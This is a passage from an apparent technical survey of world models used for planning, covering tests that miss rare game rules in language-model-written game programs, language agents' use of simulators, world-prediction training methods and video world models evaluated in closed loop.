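For the tiebreak, r is 0.0253, so 40 games miss it with probability 0.9747^40, or about 36%. With a play cost of 0.091, the expected harm is about 0.033 points per game. Reducing the probability of a miss to 1% requires

N = ln(0.01) / ln(1−0.0253) ≈ 180 games.

A rare rule that random play triggers in a fraction r of games would require a test of about 4.6/r games. For a rule triggered once in 10,000 games, that is about 46,000 games.

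Aguilar Martín varied r by changing the move limit, since random games rarely last long enough to reach a high one:

| Move limit | Random games the tiebreak decides | Chance that 40 games miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% |

The formula gives the harm at each limit if the play cost is the same at every limit. Aguilar Martín offers some support for this empirical assumption. When the limit rose from 30 to 100 moves, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of skilled games that reached it changed less, rising from 18% to 28%.

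The expected harm of 0.033 can also be misleading because it counts rejected programs as harmless. A developer who rejects one program will probably ask for another and test it on new games. If the language model never learns the missing rule from examples, a program will pass only when the sampled games don't involve that rule. Every program the developer eventually accepts will then lack the rule and do the full harm in play.

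Repeated revision creates the same problem. In one experiment, Aguilar Martín drew 120 new games for each version of a program and stopped at the first version that passed. Each sample had a 4.6% chance of missing the tiebreak, so the chance that at least one of seven samples would miss it was 28%. With GPT-5.4-mini, six of 20 programs passed without the tiebreak, about as many as expected from that 28% chance.

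A follow-up paper, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), shows that the formula, which multiplies the average play cost by the probability of acceptance, gives the exact expected harm only if cost and acceptance are uncorrelated, as they are for a single fixed program. When programs differ, the calculation should use the average cost of the accepted ones, which was 0.154 for the nine above.

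The follow-up also shows the benefit of testing on games that the language model has not seen. If the model writes a program from 40 games and the developer tests the program on 40 others, a missing rule goes unnoticed only if neither set includes a game where it applies. For the tiebreak, testing on the new games reduces the probability of an unnoticed omission from 36% to 13%.

### A limit on the harm

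The play cost of a program also has an upper bound, based on how often search uses the faulty part. Let q be the probability that, at some point in a game, search asks the program about a state for which its answer is wrong. Aguilar Martín proves that

play cost ≤ q.

The proof compares two games with the same opponent, the same search procedure and the same random numbers. In one, the agent searches with the true rules, and in the other with the faulty program. Until the search queries a faulty state, it returns the same results in both games, so the agent chooses the same moves. If the search never queries one, the games are identical. Otherwise their scores differ by at most 1, the difference between a win and a loss. The average difference therefore can't exceed q.

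Unlike the simulation lemma, this bound doesn't require small errors in every state. But q covers states simulated during search as well as those that occur in the game, so search may apply a faulty rule in many games where actual play never triggers it.

The bound can also be much higher than the actual performance loss. In one measurement, 27.5% of skilled games reached the move limit, so q for the tiebreak is probably at least 0.275, about three times the measured loss of 0.091. Many games that reach the limit would have had the same result without the tiebreak.

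### Showing examples and stating the rule

Aguilar Martín tried to repair the incomplete programs by giving the language model examples of the missing tiebreak, some from skilled games and others from positions built for this purpose, many of which could not arise in real play. Another method, based on the DAgger technique, let the flawed program play, recorded what should have happened under the true rules, and added these corrections to the examples. The results below are for GPT-5.4-mini, except where the table gives a second figure for the larger GPT-5.4.

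| Information about the tiebreak | Accuracy on the examples | Learned the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | no | 0.28 |
| 3–11 examples from the program's own games | 99.4–99.7% | no | 0.28–0.42 |
| 54 examples from real games | 95.9% for both | no | 0.35; larger model 0.42 |
| 120 examples from constructed positions | 91.6%; larger model 0.4% | no | 0.35; larger model 0.05 |
| The rule in words, plus 120 examples | 100% | yes | 0.53 |

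Each condition used one program per model and 30 or 40 games, so the individual scores are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for the score of 0.28 runs from 0.16 to 0.43. The clearer result is that none of the programs contained the tiebreak until Aguilar Martín stated it in the rules, and then the program was right on the first attempt.

A larger experiment had the same outcome. Aguilar Martín ran the synthesis 120 times with initial samples of up to 200 games, and no program included the tiebreak. Aguilar Martín later noticed that the error messages left out the correct result, so the language models had hardly any chance to learn the rule. Another 12 runs with corrected messages also failed, although in nine of them the program got everything right except the tiebreak.

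In a small test with another language model, Claude Sonnet concluded that treating such games as draws "already matched the specification", even though the examples showed otherwise. This suggests that the failures occurred partly because the written rules apparently implied a draw, so the language model had to choose between the text and the examples. A missing rule might be easier to repair if the text doesn't contradict it.

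The follow-up paper found that language models can sometimes learn a missing rule from examples. It tested them on simulated machines, including a cart that stops at a wall and a pendulum that stops at a certain angle. The written rules left out the obstacle. When the recorded movements included a collision, GPT-5 models wrote the exact missing rule in 105 of 111 attempts. They failed in all 156 attempts where the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, such as a disc.

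Further tests suggest that the hard part was identifying what kind of rule was missing. In data with collisions from many directions, a simple calculation that assumed a circle recovered the circle's position and size every time, while the language model never did. When Aguilar Martín told the language model the region's shape and location, it inferred the remaining number correctly in all 20 attempts.

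Examples can also contain too little information. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec et al., 2026) studied a simulated software team whose unfinished work, technical debt and bugs affect one another. Given the written rules, a language model wrote a program that predicted every test transition correctly. With only records of random actions, its programs predicted 43% correctly, and larger language models did no better.

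The random actions rarely built up enough debt to show how debt caused bugs. Schwoebel and colleagues therefore tested, without a language model, how quickly different ways of choosing actions could identify the right rule among 108 candidates. Choosing actions that best separated the remaining candidates identified the rule in all five test cases, after an average of 11.2 transitions. Choosing actions at random failed to identify it in two cases before the budget ran out.

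### Testing on the states that search visits

Skilled games can reveal omissions that random games miss. When Aguilar Martín added records of skilled play to the test, the accuracy of a program without the tiebreak fell from 100% to 99.96%. A test that requires perfect accuracy would reject this program, but a developer who accepts anything above 99.9% would still use it.

Even games between skilled players may not trigger the tiebreak rule. Aguilar Martín also had two equally strong agents play each other under the true rules, then tested programs without the tiebreak on the states from those games. The programs made no measurable errors, partly because evenly matched players tend to reach the limit with equal numbers of pieces. The problem did appear in matches between an agent using the program and one using the true rules. Such matches measure the loss directly, but detecting a difference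 as small as 0.091 takes at least a few hundred games.

For games with hidden information, the program also has to infer what a player can't see. Aguilar Martín constructed a game called Beacon to show how a wrong inference can pass a random test. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and has to make eight safe moves in a row to reach the final round. At each step there are two moves, and the player's type determines which one is safe. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, which the earlier moves have revealed.

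Aguilar Martín wrote a program that infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round, when it reverses the inference. Two random players both survive to that round only once in 65,536 games. In 2,000 random games, the test compared 8,156 of the program's inferences with the correct ones and found no errors. An agent using this program then lost all 1,200 games against an agent using the correct program. Two agents using the correct program always draw.

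When a skilled game replaced one of the 2,000 random games, the test found four wrong inferences and rejected the program. Beacon is an artificial game designed to make this contrast as large as possible, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. For most games, a single skilled example would reveal much less.

The formula for missed rules can also be used to interpret a passed test. Suppose a developer finishes a program, tests it on N new games and finds no errors. If more than 3/N of such games would reveal an error, the program would have less than about a 5% chance of passing. After 200 random games without an error, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of random games would reveal one. If 100 of the 200 games come from a skilled player, the limit for that player's games is 3%. Neither limit applies to players who behave differently.

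Recorded games also leave out most of the states that search evaluates, because neither player reaches them. In the follow-up experiment with the cart, a large reward lay behind the wall that the program omitted. In every episode, the planner drove the cart towards the reward and got stuck at the wall. Aguilar Martín calculated that only about 2% of the planner's queries were in states where the acceptance test was provably informative. Testing the program on the other states requires access to the true environment, or at least a way to find out what would happen in them.

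### Programs that run and programs that are right

A program that has the rules right can support much better planning than a language model that predicts each next state directly. Schwoebel and colleagues compared the two in their simulated software team. A planner looked a few actions ahead and then acted in the real simulation for 12 steps. The score was the amount of finished work, minus the number of bugs and half the technical debt.

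| How the agent chose actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning with the program, three steps ahead | 7.5 |
| Planning with the true rules, three steps ahead | 7.5 |
| A simple rule without planning | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Planning with the language model's predictions, two steps ahead | 0.0 |

The language model's predictions led to worse results than random actions, but the comparison has two weaknesses. If the system couldn't parse a reply, it assumed the action changed nothing, so some failures may be due to formatting rather than wrong predictions. The language model was also so slow that the planner could look only two steps ahead, compared with three for the program. The result comes from one small environment and doesn't show how a stronger language model would do.

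The program was reliable here because its rules were correct, but the acceptance test did not guarantee that. The test checks that a program runs and respects certain constraints, such as a quantity never becoming negative. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a smaller language model with 3 billion parameters, every program it wrote passed the test, although none was completely correct.

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, found a similar gap with larger language models. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Each tried every game three times, making 135 attempts in total. All but one of the formal models ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 had the same structure as the researchers' reference model.

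Djaffal and colleagues measured partial agreement by combining the share of the reference that a model reproduced with the share of the model that had a counterpart in the reference. The average score was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match. The most common problem was extra structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bid levels that the description explicitly excluded, giving players strategies that didn't exist in the original game. All 135 models nevertheless passed an automated checklist of expected and forbidden elements.

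These figures probably overstate the number of serious mistakes, because a description can allow more than one reasonable model, and the comparison penalised models that divided the same situation into more or fewer states. But the comparison covered only the first three transitions, so it could also miss later differences, such as a wrong tiebreak at move 100.

Djaffal and colleagues did not test how the differences affected planning, and some may have no effect. The tic-tac-toe program that Aguilar Martín checked exhaustively listed legal moves in 880 positions where the game was already over. Search never uses the move list in such positions, so these errors could not change its play.

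## Language agents that do not use good forecasts

Tree search runs its game program automatically before every move. An agent built on a language model may instead get a simulator as an optional tool, and must then decide when to run it, what to try and how to interpret the result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for text environments, distinguishes two ways to use a world model while an agent is acting. It can be a simulator, which produces possible futures to choose from, or a verifier, which screens an action the agent has already proposed. In both cases, a correct forecast helps only if it changes what the agent does.

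### How well language models predict text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict how five text environments respond to an agent's actions. Three of the environments are ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (simple science experiments) and TextWorld (text adventures). The other two, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to many different software tools), are more open-ended.

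The first measure is the share of next states that the model predicts word for word. The second, the *consistency ratio*, tests whole plans. An agent attempts a task inside the model, and the same actions are then replayed in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment from the start. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with success rates averaged over seven agents.

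| Environment | Exact next states | Success in reality | Success in the model | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 48.9% | | | | |

StableToolBench has only single-step tasks, so it has no plans to replay. Exact matching is also a strict test there, and a looser score based on shared words was 79%. TextWorld has lower accuracy than WebShop but a much higher consistency ratio, partly because exact matching counts harmless differences in wording as errors.

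Training made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best untrained model on ALFWorld and SciWorld, reached 77% and 73% after seeing three examples. On StableToolBench, no untrained model predicted any response exactly.

The ALFWorld and SciWorld models scored 99% when given a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an ALFWorld model that had to rely on what the agent had seen. It exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that could be inferred from earlier ones, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects, such as the contents of a drawer.

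WebShop's ratio of 0.67 arose mostly because agents succeeded less often in the simulated shop than in the real one. Replaying their plans in the real shop lowered success only from 21.8% to 20.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower success in simulation to search results, which are too varied to predict. When they started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Simulation also produced false successes. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini solved every task inside the model, but only 69% of its plans worked in the real environment.

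Li and colleagues then used the WebShop model as a verifier. Checking out ends the episode, so a wrong purchase can't be undone. Before each checkout, the agent simulated the result and bought the item only if the model predicted success. Otherwise, it kept shopping. With at most two checks, all seven agents improved, by 4.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5 rose from 51.0% to 53.3% and GPT-4 Turbo from 17.7% to 33.3%. Allowing up to 50 checks reduced the average gain to 3.4 points. Although the model got a fifth of next states wrong, it improved decisions in this setup, where a fixed rule determined when the agent consulted it and how the agent used its predictions.

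### A perfect simulator as an optional tool

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite arrangement, in which forecasts are perfect and agents choose whether to use them. At each turn, the agent names an action and chooses whether to carry it out or simulate it in an exact copy of the environment. Simulating leaves the real environment unchanged and adds the outcome to the agent's record of the episode. Because the copy is exact, this is the kind of intervention that Zhu and colleagues call for to separate a model's faults from a planner's.

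The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole (FrozenLake), find their way through realistic 3D rooms, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes onto targets (Sokoban). Looking ahead should be especially useful in FrozenLake and Sokoban, where mistakes can be irreversible. Qian and colleagues tested nine models that can process images under three conditions: without the simulator, with the option to use it, and with instructions to simulate every action first. Their January preprint gives the results for the third condition.

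| Model | Episodes with optional use | Success without simulator | Success with optional use | Success with required use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
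| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

When simulation was optional, success rates fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose for two. The average fell from 37% to 33%, and to 22% when simulation was required. The reported rates imply 684 episodes per model, so the GPT-5 models' gains of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

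The simulator seems to have helped the strongest model on one task, although the averages don't show it. On FrozenLake, GPT-5 succeeded 77% of the time without the simulator, 89% with optional use and 91% with required use. There were only 64 games, but one would expect a simulator to help where a single wrong step is fatal.

Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator supplying the forecasts. GPT-5 never used the generator, and only the two Llama models used it on more than a tenth of questions. Access to it changed average accuracy by at most one point. Switching to a better generator also changed accuracy by at most one point for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which had rarely or never asked for a video.

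### The price of a simulation

The turn limit explains the sharp drop in success when simulation was required more simply than a failure to understand forecasts does. Episodes were limited to 15 turns, and in the published procedure each simulation uses one turn. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it used an average of 12.3 of its 14.4 turns on simulations. That left about two turns for real actions, compared with 9.3 when it had no simulator, so its 4% success rate is hardly surprising.

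Qian and colleagues discount the step limit because they report no meaningful difference in the number of steps between conditions. But their figures show that the average across the nine models rose from 8.6 steps without the simulator to 12.7 when its use was required. The limit probably also hurt Llama 4 Maverick when use was optional, since that model ran 4.8 simulations per episode. It can't explain every drop in score, because GPT-4o ran only one simulation per three episodes and still lost four points.

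The turn limit also makes it harder to interpret the finding that episodes with more simulations succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues interpret repeated simulation as a sign of unresolved confusion. But hard episodes would produce the same pattern, because an agent that is stuck has more reason to simulate and is more likely to run out of turns.

### Not asking, misreading and not acting

To find out why forecasts failed to help, Qian and colleagues compared episodes that had different results with and without the simulator. They describe three points at which an agent can go wrong:

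- **Asking.** The agent doesn't simulate when it should, simulates needlessly or makes a vague request.
- **Reading.** It misinterprets the predicted outcome.
- **Acting.** It understands the outcome but doesn't turn it into progress, for example because it keeps replanning.

In the interactive tasks, the most common problems were repeated actions and excessive planning, which belong to the third group. In the image questions, misreading was the main problem. A vague request produced an ambiguous video, which confused the agent further. Agents also tended to simulate a single guess instead of comparing alternatives, so a plausible result could strengthen a mistaken belief.

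GPT-4o assigned the causes, and its main label agreed with human judgment in 49 of 60 cases. The researchers had used the same 60 cases to design the categories, so agreement may be lower on other cases. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some results probably changed by chance, and GPT-4o had to assign a cause to those too.

Encouraging agents to use the simulator had little effect. With a new prompt that recommended the simulator and showed only examples that used it, GPT-4o ran a simulation in 13.7% of robot-arm episodes, up from 12.9%, while GPT-5's share fell slightly. Training worked a little better. After training on 531 successful interactions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator about 13% more, and its success rate on FrozenLake rose from 45% to 48%. Its accuracy on a set of image questions it had not trained on fell by one percentage point.

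All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the July 2026 version of the study covers the same nine. There seems to be no published retest on newer models, so it's unclear whether they still tend not to simulate. That tendency may have disappeared, especially as developers have since trained agents on much more tool use.

### Learning which consequences matter

Work from 2026 mostly teaches agents about consequences during training, which avoids the problem of deciding when to call a simulator. One way is to let agents practise in a simulated environment. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language world models for seven kinds of environment, and reports that reinforcement learning with these simulators brought larger gains than training in real environments alone. Initial training on predicting the environment also improved agents' performance on seven benchmarks.

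Another way is to have the agent predict the environment's responses while it learns to act. These responses are already in its training records, so this requires no extra interaction. But predicting everything can divert training to details, such as product codes, that the agent cannot learn to predict.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. The usual loss for a word that the model gives probability p is −log p. It pushes the model's score for that word up with a strength of 1−p, so less probable words get a stronger push. Their method, PaW, uses a loss of 1−p instead, which reduces the strength to p(1−p). For a word with a probability of 1%, the push is a hundred times weaker. PaW also ignores words that the model already predicts well enough, and steps where the agent had little uncertainty about its action.

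With a small language model, PaW raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop. When Lu and colleagues restored the usual loss, the rates fell to 68.5% and 57.2%, lower than with reinforcement learning without prediction. Training with responses matched to the wrong actions brought only small gains, so the benefit depended largely on learning what each action does.

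In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the agent to predict only some parts of each response. Their method, DGS-WM, splits a response into sentences or blocks of a web page. For each piece, it calculates how probable the agent's actual next step would have been if the agent had seen only that piece. If a search returns ten sentences and the agent next looks up a film's director, the sentence that names the director should score highest. The agent learns to predict only the pieces that score at least half a standard deviation above the average, with less weight on those it already predicts well.

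The table compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning and with ECHO, a method that predicts complete responses. The question columns show the percentage of exactly correct answers, and the WebShop column shows the success rate.

| Model and training | Simple questions | Multi-step questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, no prediction | 44.6 | 18.9 | 37.8 |
| Predicting everything | 44.3 | 17.7 | 40.4 |
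| Predicting selected parts | 45.8 | 22.1 | 43.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, no prediction | 45.9 | 35.8 | 43.8 |
| Predicting everything | 48.8 | 38.2 | 45.0 |
| Predicting selected parts | 50.1 | 40.5 | 47.2 |

Selective prediction beat full prediction by 1.4 to 4.4 points. The largest gain depends heavily on one small test set. It is an average over four sets of multi-step questions, weighted equally, though one set has only 125 questions. On that set, the smaller model got 12 more questions right with selective prediction, which accounts for more than half of the 4.4 points. Still, selective prediction also did better in all 12 further comparisons, which used other models and learning algorithms.

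Ran and colleagues acknowledge that a high score means a piece of text fits the agent's next step, but not that the step was good. If the agent followed a misleading sentence, the selection method would treat that sentence as relevant.

### Valuing predicted outcomes

The method of Gao and colleagues, WM-PPO, judges consequences by whether they make success more likely. In ALFWorld, opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of useless objects, while heating a mug produces a short confirmation but completes a necessary step. At each training step:

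1. The agent proposes four actions and carries out the first.
2. A world model predicts the response to each different action.
3. A *critic*, a network that estimates the agent's chance of eventually succeeding, scores each predicted situation.
4. Training makes the action with the highest score more likely, and uses the average score to improve the critic.

The critic can be wrong, so training also replays some episodes up to a random step and continues with a different action. A comparison gets little or no weight if recent similar ones didn't match what really happened. As in value equivalence, training compares actions by their predicted value, although this world model still learns to predict the full text. After training, the agent acts without the world model or the critic.

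| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| The same, with replayed episodes | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Predicting observations (PaW) | 85.4% | 35.6% |
| Valuing predicted outcomes (WM-PPO) | 87.5% | 52.9% |

On ALFWorld, WM-PPO's advantage over PaW was not statistically significant, and much of its gain over plain reinforcement learning came with the replayed episodes. The benefit was clearer on ScienceWorld (also called SciWorld), where WM-PPO beat PaW by about 17 points, though PaW had only one training run, with the best of three settings. A version of WM-PPO whose world model stopped learning early reached only 38.7%, because the model's predictions got worse as the agent's behaviour changed. WM-PPO also needs about three to four times as many GPU-hours as reinforcement learning alone.

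### Model, agent or interface

In Qian and colleagues' interactive tasks, the forecasts were exact, so errors in the world model can't explain the poor decisions. They conclude that the agent is the bottleneck. Their evidence partly supports this, because agents often ignored correct information about the next step or kept planning after they had received it. But each simulation used a turn, and the agents received raw images with no procedure for comparing options.

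Forecasts usually helped when a procedure, rather than the agent, determined these decisions. The WebShop agents improved with a fixed check before checkout. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) builds simulation into the planning of agents that use software tools. The planner simulates a series of tool calls, revises it, and then selects a plan to carry out. Chu and colleagues cite it as a case where simulation made tool use more successful, and they also cite Qian and colleagues' warning that access to a simulator is not enough.

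A preliminary experiment by Gao and colleagues gives the most direct evidence, because it kept the agent fixed. At each step in ALFWorld, the agent proposed four actions. Choosing the most common proposal led to success in 56.9% of games. The experiment then added a critic, a separate network trained on real successes and failures, to judge the outcomes of the proposed actions, and a fixed rule acted on its judgment. Success rose to 66.4% when the critic judged predicted outcomes and to 70.4% when it judged true outcomes. Simulations didn't count as steps.

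The same experiment shows that the quality of the model still matters. Success was 61.7% with predictions from an untrained language model, almost five points lower than with the trained one. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that when an agent's own language model writes the forecasts, they mostly restate information the model already contains. They can still help by drawing this information out, as in a web agent whose success rose from 26% to 37%, but they add little that is new.

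The interface therefore probably explains more of the failure than Qian and colleagues suggest, at least when simulation was required. Their design can't fully separate the interface's effect from the effect of the agent's judgment. Separating them would require repeating the experiment with simulations that use up no turns, with the agent choosing among the simulated outcomes in one condition and a fixed rule choosing in the other.

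## Realistic video and task success: video world models in closed loop

Language agents made better use of forecasts when a fixed procedure determined how to use them. A fixed procedure also makes comparisons between world models fairer, because each model works with the same planner. *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared video generators this way. A video generator learns mostly from web videos and turns an image and a short instruction into a realistic clip. An agent can plan with one in the same loop as with any other world model. A converter translates each candidate action sequence into an input the generator accepts, which can be a text prompt, a camera path or the actions themselves. The generator produces a clip of what the agent would see after each sequence, and a judge, often a vision-language model, scores the clips. The agent then acts on the sequence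 with the best score and replans.

This evaluation is closed-loop because the agent acts on the predictions and is scored by its success rate. Open-loop evaluations score only the clips.

### What the quality scores measure

Some quality scores need only the generated clip. Image quality scores penalise blur, noise and overexposure, and aesthetic scores predict how much people would like the lighting and colours. Consistency scores measure how well objects and backgrounds keep their appearance from frame to frame.

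Other scores compare the clip with a real recording. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, while LPIPS compares features detected by a neural network and agrees more closely with human judgment. FVD compares a whole set of generated videos with a set of real ones, so a model could score well even if it matched its clips to the wrong actions.

When an agent requests a prediction for a right turn, a video generator can return a sharp, smooth clip of a left turn. A score based on the clip alone can't detect this mistake, but LPIPS can if it compares the clip with the real view after a right turn.

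### Four tasks with one planner

Zhang and colleagues used four tasks. In active recognition, an agent has to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. In image-goal navigation, it has to find the place where a photo was taken. The other two tasks are answering questions about a home, such as how many cushions are on a sofa, and controlling a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model proposed the actions. The table shows an answer score for the questions and success rates for the other three tasks.

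| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Questions | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 45.7 | 44.5% |
| SVD (1.5 billion parameters) | 57.7% | 40.3% | 46.9 | 44.0% |
| SVD, further trained | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.4 | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion) | 58.3% | 38.2% | 45.7 | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, further trained | 62.6% | 45.1% | 48.2 | |
| Wan2.2 (14 billion active) | 59.5% | 43.1% | 47.2 | |
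| Wan2.2, further trained | 62.4% | 46.5% | 48.4 | |
| Runway Gen4 | 64.8% | | | |

Navigation is the clearest test of decisions, because the agent uses the clips only to choose a route. In recognition and question answering, the clips also serve as extra views of the scene, so part of the gain may come from better perception. Small differences in the navigation results could be due to chance, since there were only 144 episodes.

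The robot arm benefited least. No generator helped without further training, and after training the best one raised the success rate by two percentage points, or four of 200 episodes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting contact between objects. However, the same SVD model raised the success rate of a weaker policy from 24% to 45%.

### Good looks and control

Zhang and colleagues plotted recognition success against the average of an image quality score and an aesthetic score. Models with better-looking video did not reliably lead to more success. Success rose more clearly with *controllability*, which is how closely a clip follows the agent's actions. They measured this as 1 − LPIPS between the predicted and true views.

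That is also a measure of visual similarity, so the result doesn't show that visual accuracy is unimportant. It suggests that a clip's resemblance to the actual outcome of the action matters much more than how good the clip looks in general.

The further training used recorded actions and the views that followed them. Increasing the number of examples from 400 to 80,000 raised Wan2.1's success rate in recognition from 60.3% to 63.3%. After this training, the small SVD model did better in recognition than the Wan models did without it, although they are about nine times as large. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding action data is more effective than starting from a better generator.

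The evidence for this is mixed. Runway Gen4, a commercial model controlled by text and not trained further, had the highest recognition score. The training also both familiarised the models with indoor scenes and let them receive actions directly instead of through text, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better control.

More computation at decision time helped too. When the average number of simulations per episode rose from 3 to 11, success in recognition rose from 53% to 61% with SVD and from 57% to 63% with Wan2.1. The extra search did not lead to visible model exploitation, but 11 simulations per episode is very few compared with the 9,000 sequences that LeWorldModel's planner tries for each plan.

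How the predicted clips were scored mattered about as much as which world model generated them. For navigation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a simple rule that picks the clip closest to the goal photo by LPIPS. Success rose from 43% to 48% with SVD and from 45% to 49% with Wan2.1, and the agent took shorter routes. As with LeWorldModel, a better way of comparing outcomes improved decisions without changing the predictions.

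### Videos that a robot can't carry out

A generator can also produce the plan. It receives an instruction such as "open the drawer" and generates a video of a robot doing this. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, then infers the actions that would produce the motion in the video, and the robot carries them out.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and averaged 16 video scores into one number for each model. That number had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the models' usefulness for producing training data, and 0.360 with their success as planners. Each of the last two correlations is based on only six models, so both are very uncertain. A measured correlation of 0.36 is then compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9.

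The success rates are clearer evidence of a gap. Each of the six planners succeeded at most 20% of the time on one task and 35% on the other, while an ordinary robot policy succeeded 77% and 66% of the time.

The individual scores also show that a model can generate good-looking video but predict motion poorly. Wan 2.6 had the best image quality of the 14 models, at 0.68, but scored only 0.12 for matching the true path of the robot's arm. Ctrl-World, a model built for robots, scored 0.35 for image quality and 0.48 for the arm's path. The comparison favours Ctrl-World because Shang and colleagues could train it on the robot data, which they could not do with commercial models such as Wan 2.6.

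*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap when it converted generated videos into actions and ran them in a physics simulator. Videos from every model scored nearly perfectly on an existing test of plausibility. Yet when the simulated robot arm used actions from the videos of Wan 2.6, the strongest general-purpose model, it put an object on a plate in only 20% of attempts and never put one in a drawer. In one of Wan 2.6's videos of a human hand, the fingers only touch an object, but it rises as if they had gripped it, so a robot that copies the motion leaves the object on the table.

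Errors in converting video into actions probably don't explain most of these failures. In the benchmark's tests, actions extracted from real videos of successful robots succeeded in 96% of replays. The conversion may work less well on generated videos, though, because they sometimes distort the robot's arm.

People don't always notice such problems either. In *Dream.exe* (2026), human ratings of physical plausibility had almost no correlation (−0.03) with success when a robot carried out the motions in the videos. The model with the highest plausibility rating had the lowest success rate.

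### When better video does help

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* ranks such tests from visual plausibility to policy improvement. It accepts that visual quality can accompany usefulness in some settings. One is planning from a generated video, where the system has to recover the motion of an object or robot from the images. *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model* (2025) compared four generators by the share of their clips from which its method could reliably recover an object's position and orientation. It concludes that reliable manipulation requires higher-quality videos that stay consistent with the task. This kind of quality is close to usefulness by definition, since a clip counts as usable only if the next stage can work with it.

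*RoboWM-Bench* provides more direct evidence. Training the video generator Cosmos on 50 recorded movements per task reduced the visible distortions of the robot's arm. The success rate rose from 10% to 50% for picking up objects and from 0% to 40% for pulling them. The training probably also taught the model more about the tasks, so the reduced distortion may not account for the whole gain.

Visual similarity was also useful in Zhang and colleagues' navigation task, where the goal was a photo. In all these cases, the relevant visual details contain information the planner needs.

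### Ranking policies without running them

Video models have so far been most successful for a different purpose, predicting which of several robot policies works best. Each policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, then the model generates the next image, and this repeats until the episode ends. A person or a vision-language model then judges whether the robot succeeded.

Evaluating policies in a world model is easier than planning with one. The developer compares a handful of policies instead of searching thousands of plans, so there is less opportunity to exploit the model's errors. Averaging over many episodes also reduces random errors.

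Researchers usually report how well predicted success rates agree with real ones. The *Pearson correlation* is 1 if the predicted and real rates lie on a rising straight line, even if every prediction is far too low. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misranks policies. Each policy's score is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, or 0 if there is none. The MMRV is the average of these scores.

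| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 0.10 |
| B | 70% | 50% | 0.10 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 0 |

Here the correlation is 0.91 and the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.067. A developer who trusts the simulator picks B and loses 10 percentage points in real task success.

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how large this loss can be. Suppose the simulator gives one of K policies the highest score and a different one is really the best. The simulator has ranked these two in the wrong order, so each has a violation at least as large as the loss. Averaged over K policies, the MMRV is then at least 2/K times the loss, and so

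loss ≤ K × MMRV / 2.

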